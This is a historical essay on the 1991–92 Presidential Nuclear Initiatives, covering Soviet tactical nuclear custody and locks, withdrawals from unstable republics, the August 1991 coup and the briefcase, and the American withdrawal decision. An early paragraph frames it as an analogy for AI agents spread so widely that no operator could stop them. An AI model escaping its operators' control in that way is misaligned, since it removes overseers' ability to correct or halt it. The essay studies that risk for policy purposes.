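# The 1991 Presidential Nuclear Initiatives: withdrawing tactical nuclear weapons for fear of losing custody, and what that suggests about dispersed AI

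## Tactical nuclear weapons and the problem of keeping control of them

The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives were parallel pledges made between September 1991 and January 1992 by George H. W. Bush for the United States, Mikhail Gorbachev for the Soviet Union and Boris Yeltsin for Russia. Together they promised to withdraw most of both sides' tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller weapons for battlefields and ships, and to destroy many of them. The pledges were not part of a treaty and were binding only politically.

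The pledges came as the Soviet Union was falling apart, and one reason for them was the fear that some of its thousands of small warheads would pass to people who no longer took orders from Moscow. The weapons had also lost much of their military purpose by then, so it is debatable how much that fear explains. The answer matters for AI agents, which pursue a task over many steps with little human supervision and can run on so many machines, in so many hands, that no single operator could stop them all. If governments pulled back a scattered weapon because they feared losing control of it, a similar fear might restrain states and companies from scattering AI.

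### What makes a nuclear weapon tactical

Strategic nuclear weapons are long-range weapons, carried by intercontinental missiles, missile submarines and heavy bombers. Tactical, or non-strategic, nuclear weapons are for use on the battlefield and in war at sea. The Director of Central Intelligence's *Soviet Tactical Nuclear Forces and Gorbachev's Nuclear Pledges* (1991) lists Soviet short-range missiles, artillery shells, nuclear land mines, and the bombs and missiles of light and medium aircraft. The Soviet navy also had nuclear torpedoes, anti-ship and anti-aircraft missiles, depth charges and sea mines.

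*Russia's Tactical Nuclear Weapons* (Arbman and Thornton, 2003) reviews the usual tests for telling tactical weapons from strategic ones and finds none that works alone. Range doesn't settle how to classify weapons in the middle. Explosive power doesn't work either, since one American bomb that counts as non-strategic has a yield of 170 kilotons, while some American strategic cruise missiles have a yield of only 5. The same target can be tactical early in a war and strategic later. Defining tactical weapons as those left out of the treaties on longer-range weapons would make China's intercontinental missiles tactical. The Russian foreign ministry uses distance, with strategic weapons for targets more than 5,000 kilometres away, tactical ones for targets up to 300 kilometres behind the enemy's front, and an "operational" class that extends to 600.

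Control of a nuclear weapon depends more on who has it than on its range. Most Soviet tactical launchers were dual-capable, meaning that the same gun, rocket or aircraft also used conventional munitions, so they belonged to ordinary units. The Director of Central Intelligence counted some 9,000 nuclear-capable artillery pieces in active units, including the artillery regiments of virtually every Soviet manoeuvre division. There were also about 6,700 nuclear-capable aircraft in the air forces, 158 surface ships and 224 submarines. These figures include everything technically able to fire a nuclear weapon. Far fewer would have had a nuclear mission in practice, but almost any large Soviet formation was a possible user of nuclear weapons.

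The warheads had to be kept close to the units that would fire them. A howitzer reaches a few tens of kilometres and the common Scud missile about 300, and Soviet plans had assumed a large offensive deep into Western Europe. De Andreis and Calogero (1995), in *The Soviet Nuclear Weapon Legacy*, estimate that the Soviet stock in Eastern Europe before the withdrawals of 1989 to 1991 was about 2,100 warheads for land forces and 900 for air forces. The smallest weapons included nuclear mines that a man could carry, which American analysts associated with the special-forces brigades.

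### Custody and use control

Keeping control of a nuclear weapon requires both custody and use control. Custody means that people who obey the central authority physically hold and guard the weapon. Use control consists of the technical and procedural barriers that stop whoever holds the weapon from setting it off without authorisation. Either can fail alone. A stolen warhead with a good lock is out of custody but, for a while, still under use control. Unlocked nuclear torpedoes on a submarine with a loyal crew are in custody, but no lock stops the crew from using them without authorisation.

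The fullest contemporary account of the Soviet arrangements came from Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer who had interviewed Soviet ones. Blair (1992), in *Break-up of the U.S.S.R*, named five main safeguards below the level of the top leadership:

- a separate chain of command for the people who looked after warheads
- storage of tactical warheads away from the units that would fire them
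- close monitoring of those units from above
- electronic means of disabling missile launchers and lower command posts
- blocking devices that physically impeded unauthorised use

In September 1991 the head of the Soviet army's missile and artillery troops said that they kept nuclear ammunition apart from the launchers (quoted in Handler 1999, *Russian Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement Rates and Storage Site Capacity*). A battery commander who decided on his own to fire a nuclear shell would therefore have had guns but no nuclear shell to put in them. Separate storage prevented accidents and impulsive acts, but it would not have stopped a commander who was ready to go to the depot and take a shell.

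At the depot, the battery commander would have met guards and custodians. The guards kept out thieves and small raiding parties. In Blair's account, the custodians were elite volunteers under the Defence Ministry, so the commander could not order them to hand over a shell. They needed an order from the high command. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, describes how such an order worked in the early decades. It carried authorisation codes, which the unit compared with codes that the General Staff had sent out in advance. The custodians took the weapon out of storage only after this check, then moved it to an agreed point and fitted it to a missile or loaded it on an aircraft. The codes protected against a forged order, but they were a paper procedure and did nothing to disable a warhead already in the wrong hands.

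A permissive action link, a coded lock that prevents a nuclear weapon from being armed without the right code, is meant for that last case. If our commander had overpowered the custodians and driven off with a shell, only such a lock could have kept him from detonating it. Blair said that designers built such devices to resist tampering for a finite period, and that people with enough time could get around virtually any of them. In 1992 he was still proposing equipment that would let headquarters disable a weapon by radio after attackers had overwhelmed its guards, which suggests that few Soviet warheads, if any, had such equipment.

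The 12th Main Directorate of the Defence Ministry was at the centre of the custody system, and it still stores, guards and transports Russia's nuclear warheads. During the first decade of the Soviet arsenal, the nuclear industry had kept the weapons, often in pieces that specialist crews had to assemble. Podvig dates the directorate's responsibility for them to 1958. According to Handler, the directorate took possession of each warhead as it left the factory, controlled its movements, serviced it and set the security standards for everyone else. It had some 30,000 servicemen in 1998, nearly half of them officers.

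However, the 12th Main Directorate held only the large national stockpiles. The army, navy, air force, air defence forces and rocket forces had their own regional and front-line depots, and each service had its own 6th Directorate to oversee the safety and accounting of its warheads. The 12th Main Directorate took over the navy's and air force's weapons only in 1998. So in 1991 the people looking after many tactical warheads probably belonged to the same service as the people who would have fired them. There seems to have been less separation here than Blair describes.

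At sea there was hardly any separation. Podvig notes that the crew took custody of naval weapons once the weapons were aboard. In 1991 the Director of Central Intelligence reported that some surface ships, and all submarines on routine patrol, sailed with tactical nuclear warheads.

The earliest Soviet nuclear weapons had no locks, and Podvig says only that blocking devices arrived "much later". In September 1991 Gennady Pavlov, who had thirty years' experience with Soviet nuclear systems, told a US Senate subcommittee that the country's 15,000 tactical weapons had fewer mechanical and electronic locks than the strategic ones and were easier to move, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet ICBMs Called Secure During Coup* (1991). Blair, who testified beside him, later said more precisely that troops needed a code from higher authority to dispatch or detonate most tactical weapons, but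 that most of those weapons lacked a sufficient lock on the warhead itself, and the main barrier was on the container or the launcher.

A lock on a launcher stops a disobedient crew from firing, but it offers no protection once somebody has removed the warhead and taken it elsewhere. A lock inside the warhead still works after custody has been lost.

Accounts of the locks on strategic weapons varied too. The Los Angeles Times reported that Pavlov and Blair told senators at the hearing that all Soviet long-range weapons had electronic locks. A year later Blair listed the long-range cruise missiles on aircraft and submarines among the poorly protected weapons. Neither witness could point to a published list of which warheads had which devices. Blair wanted the two governments to exchange this information, so it was evidently still missing in 1992. The locks on older tactical warheads were almost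 certainly weaker on the whole than those on strategic missiles, but nobody outside the Soviet system could say how many warheads had no useful lock at all.

### Ready for use, or safe from misuse

Armies wanted tactical nuclear weapons to be ready for use in war, which limited how heavily they could lock the warheads and how far from the guns they could store them. The standard terms are negative control, which means preventing use without authorisation, and positive control, which means ensuring use once it is authorised. Strengthening negative control makes positive control slower and harder. De Andreis and Calogero give the example of storing a warhead apart from its missile, which guards against mutiny, misjudgement and fire but also delays carrying out a legitimate order.

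Tactical weapons made this conflict worse because they stood near the expected front, where an enemy might overrun or bomb them in the first days of a war. Security experts during the Cold War commonly discussed such "use them or lose them" scenarios. A commander in that position wants warheads close by and the codes early, but a government worried about mutiny doesn't want the commander to have either.

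The Soviet Union leaned further towards negative control than the United States did. It generally kept its nuclear forces at a lower state of alert, and Blair judged its safeguards stricter than those of any other nuclear power, including the United States. The Soviet safety record gives his judgment some support. In *Reducing the Nuclear Dangers from the Former Soviet Union*, Ash Carter, later the US defence secretary, considered that record impressive and counted no major incident since the first Soviet bomb in 1949.

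Tactical weapons are still harder to control because they are small and numerous, however good the system is. An artillery shell fits on a lorry, whereas a gang or a rebel militia could not drive away with a heavy missile in a silo, and the missile's crew cannot launch it without codes from the General Staff. Every additional depot needs loyal guards, reliable officers and an accurate inventory, and the system is only as secure as its worst depot. In war, release codes for thousands of shells would have to reach far more people than codes for a few hundred silos, and any of those people could leak them. De Andreis and Calogero state as a general rule that control becomes more difficult as weapons become more numerous and more dispersed. They add that Moscow might have built fewer and spread them less widely had anyone there seriously imagined that the state could break up.

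The obvious remedy is central storage, which means holding warheads apart from combat units under the 12th Main Directorate, though not necessarily at a distant site. This reduces readiness, since warheads at a national depot may be far from the ports and airfields that would need them. Moving them is also dangerous. The National Intelligence Council's *Impact of Republic Sovereignty on Soviet Strategic Forces* (1991), based on information up to 16 September of that year, warned that large or unplanned movements by road and rail would expose warheads to seizure or sabotage, and that disgruntled ethnic groups might block the lines.

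The National Intelligence Council was otherwise fairly reassuring, judging Soviet physical security and use control generally well suited to preventing theft or unauthorised use. But it could not vouch for any of these measures in events such as a nationwide civil war, and it thought much would depend on whether the General Staff held together. A group at Harvard under Kurt Campbell was more worried. In a passage that De Andreis and Calogero reproduce, the group accepted that Soviet engineers had provided for madness, terrorism and perhaps a minor mutiny, but did not find it credible that they had also provided for revolution and secession across dozens of weapon types and five armed services.

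These positions differ less than they seem to. A lock delays a thief until loyal troops arrive, so use control could make up for a short lapse in custody but not a long one. Even Blair, the most confident of the experts about the system in normal times, accepted that if the military lost its coherence and did not recover it fairly soon, the locks would be overcome, possibly with the help of the units guarding them.

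### The Soviet arsenal in autumn 1991

The National Intelligence Council estimated the entire Soviet stockpile at about 30,000 warheads, roughly a third of them on intercontinental and submarine-launched missiles. In May 1992 a CIA official gave Congress the same total with a margin of 5,000 either way, which he said "gives you a sense of how uncertain it is".

The uncertainty was even greater for tactical warheads alone, which the Director of Central Intelligence estimated at between 7,500 and 15,000. Handler compares two other estimates that show where the difficulty lay. Robert Norris and William Arkin, American analysts working from open sources, made one in July 1991. Alexei Arbatov, a Russian parliamentarian and defence specialist, made the other later.

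| Warheads for | US intelligence, November 1991 | Norris and Arkin, July 1991 | Arbatov, for 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-range missiles | 2,500–6,000 | 2,800 | 4,000 |
| Artillery | 1,500–3,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Nuclear land mines | 50–200 | no figure | 700 |
| Tactical aircraft | 2,000–3,500 | 4,000 | 7,000 |
| Ships and submarines | 1,000–2,000 | 2,200 | 3,000 |
| Naval aircraft | 300–800 | 1,200 | 2,000 |
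| Land-based anti-aircraft missiles | not included | 2,800 | 3,000 |
| Total | about 7,500–15,000 | 15,000 | 21,700 |

Some of the disagreement is about definitions. American intelligence did not count land-based anti-aircraft missiles as tactical and the other two estimates did, which accounts for about 3,000 warheads. The rest comes from not knowing how many warheads there were. That uncertainty is greatest for nuclear land mines, where it also matters most for theft because some were portable. Arbatov's figure for them is more than three times the top of the American range.

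The Soviet custodians may still have had an accurate count. A general in the 12th Main Directorate said in December 1991 that every warhead and its main components had serial numbers, which allowed inspectors to follow each one from production to dismantlement. But foreign governments could not check this. Their estimates of the total were uncertain by several thousand warheads, so they could not have noticed if ten had gone missing.

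The warheads were also spread widely. The Director of Central Intelligence counted 146 storage locations serving the tactical forces. Of these, 118 held warheads for particular combat units, and 28 were national stockpile sites, larger repositories for many kinds of munition. Almost 60 per cent of the 146 were in Russia, and most of the others were in Ukraine and Byelorussia, now Belarus. American officials later said there had been more than 500 nuclear storage sites in 1990, a broader count that included Eastern Europe and the depots of the strategic forces.

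Tactical weapons had apparently been deployed in all fifteen Soviet republics, while strategic weapons were in only Russia, Ukraine, Byelorussia and Kazakhstan. By the autumn of 1991 the military had already withdrawn many tactical warheads from the outlying republics, but CIA figures that Handler cites imply that 3,000 to 6,000 were still outside Russia.

### The Soviet collapse in dates

- 9 November 1989: East Germany opens the Berlin Wall. Soviet nuclear warheads have by then left Hungary, and those in Poland and Czechoslovakia follow by May 1990.
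- 11 March 1990: Lithuania declares its independence from the Soviet Union.
- 1990 to early 1991: Moscow withdraws tactical weapons from every republic that does not also host strategic ones, by the dating of NTI, an American non-proliferation organisation.
- 3 October 1990: Germany reunites, with Soviet troops and warheads still in its eastern part.
- Summer 1991: the last Soviet warheads leave Germany, in late June according to Arbman and Thornton and in August according to De Andreis and Calogero.
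- 31 July 1991: Bush and Gorbachev sign START I, a treaty that limits strategic weapons and leaves tactical ones alone.
- 19–21 August 1991: senior Soviet officials attempt a coup against Gorbachev and fail.
- 24 August 1991: Ukraine's parliament declares independence.
- 27 September 1991: Bush announces the American withdrawals.
- 5 October 1991: Gorbachev replies with pledges of his own.
- 1 December 1991: Ukrainians vote for independence in a referendum.
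- 8 December 1991: the leaders of Russia, Ukraine and Belarus declare that the Soviet Union has ceased to exist.
- 25 December 1991: Gorbachev resigns. He hands over to Yeltsin the briefcase with the codes for a strategic nuclear attack, the scene with which Lunev (1995), in *Do the Russians Know Where Their Nuclear Weapons Are?*, begins.

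## Soviet withdrawals from regions in revolt, and the August 1991 coup

The Soviet military was moving tactical warheads back to Russia well before Bush's September 1991 speech. It did so quietly and largely without American prompting, which shows that fear of losing custody could be enough to prompt a withdrawal.

In a 2012 interview, Viktor Esin, a general who held a senior staff post in the Soviet strategic missile forces from 1989, said that in the late 1980s the military began secretly moving tactical nuclear weapons from Eastern Europe, the Baltic republics, Central Asia and the Caucasus to central storage in Russia. Budjeryn reports his account in *Non-Proliferation and State Succession* (2022). Esin was well placed to hear of the withdrawals, but he was speaking more than twenty years later, and his own service handled long-range missiles rather than artillery shells and short-range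 rockets.

Handler collected what officials said at the time or soon afterwards, which makes it possible to check Esin's account region by region.

| Region | When the last tactical warheads left | Who said so |
|---|---|---|
| Czechoslovakia | March 1990 | Soviet foreign ministry, 1991 |
| Poland | First half of 1990 | Commander of Soviet troops in Poland, 1991 |
| Hungary | Summer of 1990 (on 30 June in some reports) | Soviet defence ministry and a retired Hungarian general, 1991 |
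| Eastern Germany | June or July 1991 | Soviet foreign and defence ministers, 1991 |
| Armenia, Azerbaijan, Georgia | By the summer of 1990 | Three Russian generals, 1992 |
| Baltic republics | No firm date, probably by early 1991 | Soviet defence ministry, 1991 |
| Central Asia | By the end of 1991 | A general of the 12th Main Directorate, 1992 |

### Eastern Europe and the Soviet republics

Moscow announced some of its withdrawals from Eastern Europe publicly. Gorbachev said in May 1989 that 500 warheads would leave, and according to his defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, they were back in the Soviet Union by 20 December. In June 1990 the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, announced the removal of 1,500 warheads from Central Europe.

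Fear of losing custody was at most one motive for withdrawing the warheads from Eastern Europe. Soviet doctrine had become more defensive in 1986 and 1987, so warheads positioned to support an offensive were less useful. Some of the missiles were old, and after the Berlin Wall opened the host countries wanted the Soviet army out. The army took its warheads home more than a year before its troops left Czechoslovakia and about a year before they left Hungary, but any army in those circumstances would probably have done the same.

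The withdrawals inside the Soviet Union are better evidence of a fear of losing custody, because the army was not leaving those regions. Soviet troops were still in the Baltic states at the end of 1991, long after most of the warheads had apparently gone.

The withdrawal dates are most certain for the Caucasus. General Viktor Samsonov, who had commanded the military district covering Armenia, Azerbaijan and Georgia, said in March 1992 that all the district's nuclear weapons had left before the summer of 1990. Russia's vice-president had recently said that some were still there, so Samsonov had checked again and found none. Two other generals confirmed the removal but gave different reasons. Vladimir Korotkov said the military feared another earthquake like the one that struck Armenia in December 1988. Sergei Zelentsov of the 12th Main Directorate said the military had advance information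 about possible widespread violence and moved the weapons long before the fighting began.

Both reasons may be true. The earthquake also led to some American pressure. Western diplomats told the Washington Post that the United States was concerned about poor construction and had quietly raised the safety of the warheads with Moscow.

American intelligence supports Zelentsov on the motive. In September 1991 the National Intelligence Council wrote that the Soviet military leadership had grown more worried about internal threats since the late 1980s. It judged that the General Staff, at the centre of the high command, had responded with extra measures, including removing some warheads from storage sites in Armenia, Azerbaijan, Georgia and the Baltic states. The council did not present this as established fact, or say that all the warheads had been removed. Its assessment is also the best indication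 of who ordered the removals, though it is unclear whether Gorbachev approved them.

The Baltic evidence is weaker. Gorbachev hinted at a removal in October 1989, when he said in Finland that Soviet tactical weapons could no longer reach northern Europe from any point on Soviet territory. In July 1991 Blair told a congressional committee that he doubted any nuclear weapons remained in the Baltics. He thought the removals from restive republics had begun in 1990 and had largely ended by the Gulf War in early 1991, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bush, Soviet Official Offer Reassurances on A-Arms* (1991).

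However, in November 1991 an Estonian writer, Jüri Liim, claimed that close to 300 warheads and bombs were still in underground hangars at the Tartu airfield. His article appears in translation in JPRS's *Arms Control* (1992), a US government publication. Tartu did have a base for medium bombers, but Liim did not name his informants. A week later Alexei Arbatov said on Soviet television that the Baltic weapons were said to be gone and, when asked, gave the Ministry of Defence as the source. He had only conflicting information about Georgia and Moldova.

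The withdrawals reached Central Asia last. According to Skootsky's *An Annotated Chronology of Post-Soviet Nuclear Disarmament 1991-1994* (1995), Zelentsov said in February 1992 that outside Russia only Ukraine and Belarus still had tactical warheads. But that same month the president of Turkmenistan told US Secretary of State James Baker that his country had three sets of them. Baker later wrote that Washington already knew about these weapons, and that Moscow had disarmed and deactivated them without telling the Turkmens. So Zelentsov was probably not quite right, and Turkmenistan's president did not know the condition of the nuclear weapons in his own country.

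Esin's date of the late 1980s therefore fits Eastern Europe and perhaps the Baltic republics, but the last warheads left the Caucasus in about mid-1990 and Central Asia in 1991 or later.

These weapons were a small part of the arsenal. The Arms Control Association, a private American group, counted more than 2,000 tactical weapons outside Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan before the upheavals of 1991, out of about 17,000 in all, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Fears Arms Race Among Soviet States*. The military also kept the weapons it moved, and there is no sign that it destroyed warheads at this stage because of the unrest. Fear of losing custody led the Soviet command to gather its weapons in safer places, a much smaller sacrifice than giving them up.

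### The reports from Baku

Events in Azerbaijan in January 1990 did much to draw Western attention to the danger. Anti-Armenian riots broke out on 13 January. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Soviet Troops Die in Ethnic Fighting* (1990) that Moscow had authorised its forces to fire to defend arms and ammunition dumps after a series of attacks on government weapons stores. The army moved into Baku, the Azerbaijani capital, on 19 January and took control the next day. More than a hundred people died in the street fighting, according to *Russia (Soviet Union): Azerbaijan*, an entry in UCDP, a Swedish database of armed conflicts.

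The following month the Washington Times reported that separatists had stormed a nuclear weapons facility in the area. Its source, an unnamed American intelligence official, said that "armed dissidents almost captured a nuclear weapon" before Soviet troops drove them off.

The evidence for this attack is weak. Yevgeny Velikhov, vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, said in March 1990 that as far as he knew nobody had tried to capture such a site during the riots, and that it would have been impossible anyway. In November 1991, Arbatov still called the press reports unconfirmed. Handler, who weighed the evidence most carefully, could not tell whether the attackers had reached a nuclear depot or some other military installation, and thought the depot might already have been empty.

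There is better evidence that Moscow was worried about nuclear weapons near Baku. The CIA director, William Webster, told the Washington Times that the Soviet Union had sent additional troops to protect the storage site. Velikhov, who was trying to play the matter down, conceded that such sites were part of the reason for sending troops. The two men had opposite interests in how the story looked, so their agreement is fairly strong evidence. It also makes it less likely that the depot was empty, since Moscow would have had little reason to rush troops to guard an empty one. Warheads could have been there in January according to Samsonov's and Korotkov's dates for the withdrawal, but not according to Zelentsov's.

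Crowds had been attacking ordinary arms depots, so the Soviet military had cause for alarm even if nobody attacked the nuclear site. In November 1990 Yazov publicly declared that nuclear weapons would stay under the control of the unified Soviet armed forces, and his ministry then began a special programme to ensure this. Before the coup, a ministry spokesman told the Los Angeles Times that elite units with authority to open fire now protected the depots of nuclear mines and artillery shells. If attackers reached a depot, he said, helicopters and airborne troops would seal off the area and crush them. The military was also reconsidering its electronic locks.

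Officials were much less open about the withdrawals themselves. Moscow denied them in June 1990. In September the chief of the General Staff, Mikhail Moiseyev, apparently confirmed to the Washington Post that warheads had left areas of ethnic conflict, but the Defence Ministry denied it again within days.

### The dangers of moving warheads

Removing warheads from a threatened depot ends the danger there, but the warheads are more exposed in transit. During the January crisis, marchers in Baku trapped Soviet troops in their barracks and blocked every approach to the city with people, buses and trucks, according to a Soviet newspaper quoted by the Los Angeles Times (1990). A nuclear convoy leaving that day would have had to stop at the barricades or shoot its way through.

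The Soviet plan for defending depots would have been hard to apply to a convoy. Guards at a depot can hold out behind fences and walls until the helicopters arrive, and commanders know in advance where the fight will be. A train has only the guards on board to protect it, and because it can't leave the rails, a crowd on the line can stop it somewhere nobody has prepared to defend. An unexpected bottleneck in the rail network, which also worried the National Intelligence Council, could do the same.

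The guards might not have been reliable either. AUSA's *With all the Turmoil in the Soviet Union, are Moscow's Nukes Safe?*, a commentary from an association that supports the US Army, questioned how hard Russian soldiers would fight to keep warheads from Latvians, Azerbaijanis or others who made a concerted effort to seize them.

The safest time to move warheads is therefore early, while the trains still run and local officials still obey, though the need to move them is least visible then. A government that waited for proof of civil war would have to move them when it was most dangerous. If Zelentsov's account of the Caucasus is right, the military understood this. Secrecy also makes an ambush less likely, which may partly explain the denials. Special units, often working in secret, took weapons apart for the journey and reassembled them afterwards, so a weapon stolen in transit would presumably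 have been less useful.

### Nuclear command during the coup

Until August 1991, the main worry was that rebels, thieves or a rogue officer would get hold of a weapon. In the Los Angeles Times article *Several Experts Say Coup Raised Scary Questions on Nuclear Controls* (1991), the American arms control expert Wolfgang Panofsky pointed out that the coup posed a different problem, the loss of control at the top.

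Three people had terminals for authorising the use of strategic nuclear weapons: the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. The president's terminal was in a briefcase code-named Cheget, which officers kept near him wherever he went. According to a Brookings paper on Russian nuclear policy, the launch codes were in the General Staff's war rooms, where the General Staff and the KGB, the Soviet security service, evidently shared custody of them.

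Tsypkin's *Adventures of the "Nuclear Briefcase"* (2004) translates evidence from the plotters' prosecutors about what happened to the briefcase. On 18 August Gorbachev was on holiday at Foros in Crimea, and three officers were on watch in a guesthouse about a hundred metres from his house. At 16:32 the officers lost all communications except a radio telephone to a local exchange, which soon stopped answering. The KGB, which controlled the president's communications, had cut him off. General Valentin Varennikov, the commander of the ground forces and one of the plotters, told the senior officer on watch that this was how it should be and that it would last 24 hours.

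The failure caused little alarm in Moscow. Colonel Viktor Boldyrev, who headed the General Staff division responsible for the president's link, heard about it soon after five o'clock. The next morning a duty officer told him that a rockslide near Foros had damaged the cable. By then Boldyrev had heard on the radio that an Emergency Committee had taken power, and he understood that the link had been cut deliberately. His superior ordered the officers and the terminal back to Moscow. The officers left Gorbachev's residence by 14:00 on 19 August and flew out that evening with the terminal, its memory erased.

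Gorbachev therefore could not authorise anything from the afternoon of 18 August until the coup collapsed. The other two terminals belonged to Yazov, one of the plotters, and Moiseyev, whose role is disputed. Tsypkin counts Moiseyev as a supporter of the coup, but Gorbachev said he was not and briefly made him defence minister afterwards. The Los Angeles Times also corrected its report that Moiseyev had backed the coup.

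The plotters do not seem to have gained any usable launch authority. According to Tsypkin's sources, operators in Moscow deactivated the two remaining terminals once the president's had vanished. There is no evidence that Gennady Yanaev, the vice-president whom the plotters put in Gorbachev's place, ever received one. Blair told senators in September that the heads of the navy, the air force and the strategic rocket forces had agreed among themselves to disobey any launch order from the plotters. He found it "unsettling" that the crucial obstacle was the opposition of individual commanders, the Los Angeles Times reported. The rocket forces' commander, Yuri Maksimov, also ordered mobile long-range missiles back to their bases as a signal to Washington that the arsenal was under control. That detail is second-hand, from a magazine report cited by Spring (1991), in *Who Controls the Soviet Nuclear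 Arsenal?*

Accounts conflict on whether anyone could have launched a strike during those three days:

- Boldyrev testified that disconnecting the president's terminal disabled the whole command system.
- Yuri Maslyukov, the head of the Soviet military-industrial commission, said that the General Staff could still have launched a retaliatory strike without the president.
- Moiseyev told an Italian newspaper that he had been in complete control of the arsenal and had blocked the politicians out, according to The Moscow Times.
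- Blair later concluded, in a paper for the Commission to Assess the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States, that the power to launch had rested with Yazov and Moiseyev.

Much of the conflict disappears if the terminals conveyed political permission while the military physically held the codes. Switching off the terminals would then have shut out the politicians but left the General Staff able to act. On this reading, the Soviet military kept custody of the strategic weapons throughout, but the country's civilian leader lost control of them for three days.

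Tactical weapons were a secondary concern in the crisis. Roald Sagdeyev, a former head of the Soviet space programme, thought it likely that the plotters had obtained Gorbachev's codes, but he considered tactical weapons the smaller danger because their warheads were generally not within easy reach of the launchers. The earlier withdrawals to central storage had made warheads from regions such as Azerbaijan safer from crowds. They would have been little help against a coup that Yazov, the defence minister, had joined, because his ministry included the 12th Main Directorate, which ran the national depots.

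### What Washington knew

On 21 August Bush said publicly that he saw no reason to be concerned about Soviet nuclear security. The same day the Soviet foreign minister, Alexander Bessmertnykh, said that the military command structure had not changed in any way. By then Gorbachev's nuclear command terminal had been out of use for three days.

Senator Sam Nunn met Gorbachev in Moscow on 2 September and discussed with him how nuclear weapons had been controlled during the coup. Nunn was not reassured, according to the National Security Archive (2021), which published the record of their conversation. In mid-November a political scientist complained on Soviet television that no official had yet said where the briefcase and its officer had gone. The hour-by-hour account appeared only in 1993, in the prosecutors' book.

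American intelligence analysts thus had to judge the Soviet controls before anyone in the West knew exactly how they had worked in August. The National Intelligence Council's estimate, which used information only up to 16 September, was generally reassuring but made exceptions for civil war and a divided General Staff. The coup had come close to dividing the General Staff, since senior officers had to decide for themselves whom to obey. Bush announced the American withdrawals on 27 September.

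## The American decision to withdraw ground-launched weapons

The United States had begun giving up its short-range nuclear weapons more than a year before the coup, though slowly. In May 1990 Bush cancelled a replacement for the Lance, a short-range missile, along with new warheads for the nuclear artillery in Europe. That July a NATO summit called for removing nuclear artillery from Europe, but only under an agreement with Moscow, and by September 1991 the talks had not started. Bush then gave up on negotiating and decided to destroy the shells and missile warheads whether or not Moscow did the same.

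The fullest account of the decision is Susan Koch's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* (Koch 2012), which draws on interviews with the participants. Koch held senior arms control posts in the Pentagon, the White House and elsewhere in government between 1982 and 2007. A shorter paper with the same title (Koch 2018) restates the findings. The participants were recalling events from about twenty years earlier, and all of them considered the initiative a success. Newspaper reports from the time and declassified orders help to check their accounts.

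### Three weeks in September

Bush thought of a unilateral move on nuclear weapons while on holiday in Kennebunkport, Maine, according to the National Security Archive's (2016) summary of the memoir he wrote with Brent Scowcroft, his national security adviser. On 5 September, two weeks after the coup collapsed, Bush told the National Security Council that he wanted a "handful" of proposals that "would put us on the offense". Scowcroft suggested getting rid of all tactical nuclear weapons except those delivered by aircraft.

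This suited General Colin Powell, who as chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff was the country's most senior officer. Powell had already tried to scrap nuclear artillery, but the Army and the defence secretary, Dick Cheney, had opposed him, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *When the Nuke Plan Changed* (2011). He now ordered the Joint Staff, the officers who worked for him, to prepare proposals, which a small group under General Gary Curtin did. Cheney then changed them, and his civilian staff added the call for the Soviet Union to reciprocate, Koch found.

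The group could work fast because officials had discussed many of the ideas before and because the government's arms control agencies took no part. American and Soviet negotiators had needed nearly a decade to produce START I, and a proposal that went through the usual committees would probably have leaked or been scaled back. The agencies joined in after the announcement. On 10 October a National Security Council official sent a paper on the Soviet reply to the State Department, the Energy Department, the CIA and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, among others.

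The newspapers gave a different account. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Global Nuclear Threat Eased, Hardly Ended*, published just after the speech, Bush asked Cheney for a plan that the Soviet Union could quickly match. Cheney's first plan covered only naval weapons. Bush rejected it as too narrow and asked for one covering all tactical weapons, and Cheney returned with the broader package on 16 September.

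Each version favors the people it came from. The memoir credits Bush and Scowcroft with the ideas, and the officials who briefed reporters on the night of the speech described a bold president overruling a cautious Pentagon. But the versions are compatible. Cheney had defended nuclear artillery until then, so he may well have first tried to satisfy Bush with a plan that kept those weapons. In both versions, Bush wanted something sweeping and the Pentagon wrote it in under three weeks.

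Allies had almost no say. Letters describing the initiative reached selected heads of government and NATO's secretary-general on the morning of 27 September, and Bush then telephoned the leaders of France, Britain and Germany, and also Gorbachev and Yeltsin. In his speech that evening he thanked the allied leaders for their "valuable counsel". Koch reports that the letters and calls came too late for detailed consultation, though John Major, the British prime minister, raised two issues.

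In the transcript of their call, released by the National Security Archive, Gorbachev asked Bush whether the United States was acting unilaterally and calling on the Soviet Union to consider steps of its own. Bush confirmed that it was. Arms control specialists call this a reciprocal unilateral measure, a step that one state takes on its own and invites, but does not require, the other to match.

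### What Bush announced

In an Oval Office address on 27 September, Bush said the United States would eliminate all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons worldwide, bringing home and destroying the artillery shells and missile warheads. It would also take tactical nuclear weapons off its ships and attack submarines, but would keep nuclear bombs for aircraft in Europe. He argued that opening talks now "would only perpetuate these systems", and that the events of August required "swifter, bolder action" (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1991).

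By Koch's figures, the ground-launched weapons were about 1,000 artillery shells and 700 Lance warheads in Europe, and another 400 shells and Lance warheads in the United States. Cheney and Powell gave reporters the same total of about 2,100 the next day, including 850 for Lance, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Orders Bombers Off Alert in First Stage of Nuclear Cuts* (1991). If both sources counted the same way, the United States held about 150 Lance warheads and 250 shells at home.

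Cheney and Powell also said that 1,700 of the weapons were overseas, mostly in Europe and South Korea. Koch places all 1,700 in Europe, so one of the two accounts is probably rounded or simplified. The difference can't be large, because South Korea had only about 100 American nuclear weapons of all kinds by then.

Destroying the warheads mattered more for these weapons than for long-range missiles. START I required the two sides to eliminate launchers and bombers but not warheads, because a warhead without a launcher cannot reach its target. The Army's howitzers, however, also fired conventional shells and would stay in service, so the only way to end their nuclear role for good was to destroy the nuclear shells.

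Nobody would be able to check that this had happened. In a fact sheet attached to Cheney's order, the government said it did not envisage formal verification for short-range and naval weapons (U.S. Department of Defense, *Reducing the United States Nuclear Arsenal*, 1991). It was willing to discuss confidence-building measures and hoped the new openness in Moscow would help. Inspectors could not have counted warheads without agreed rules, and settling those rules would have required the long negotiation that Bush wanted to avoid.

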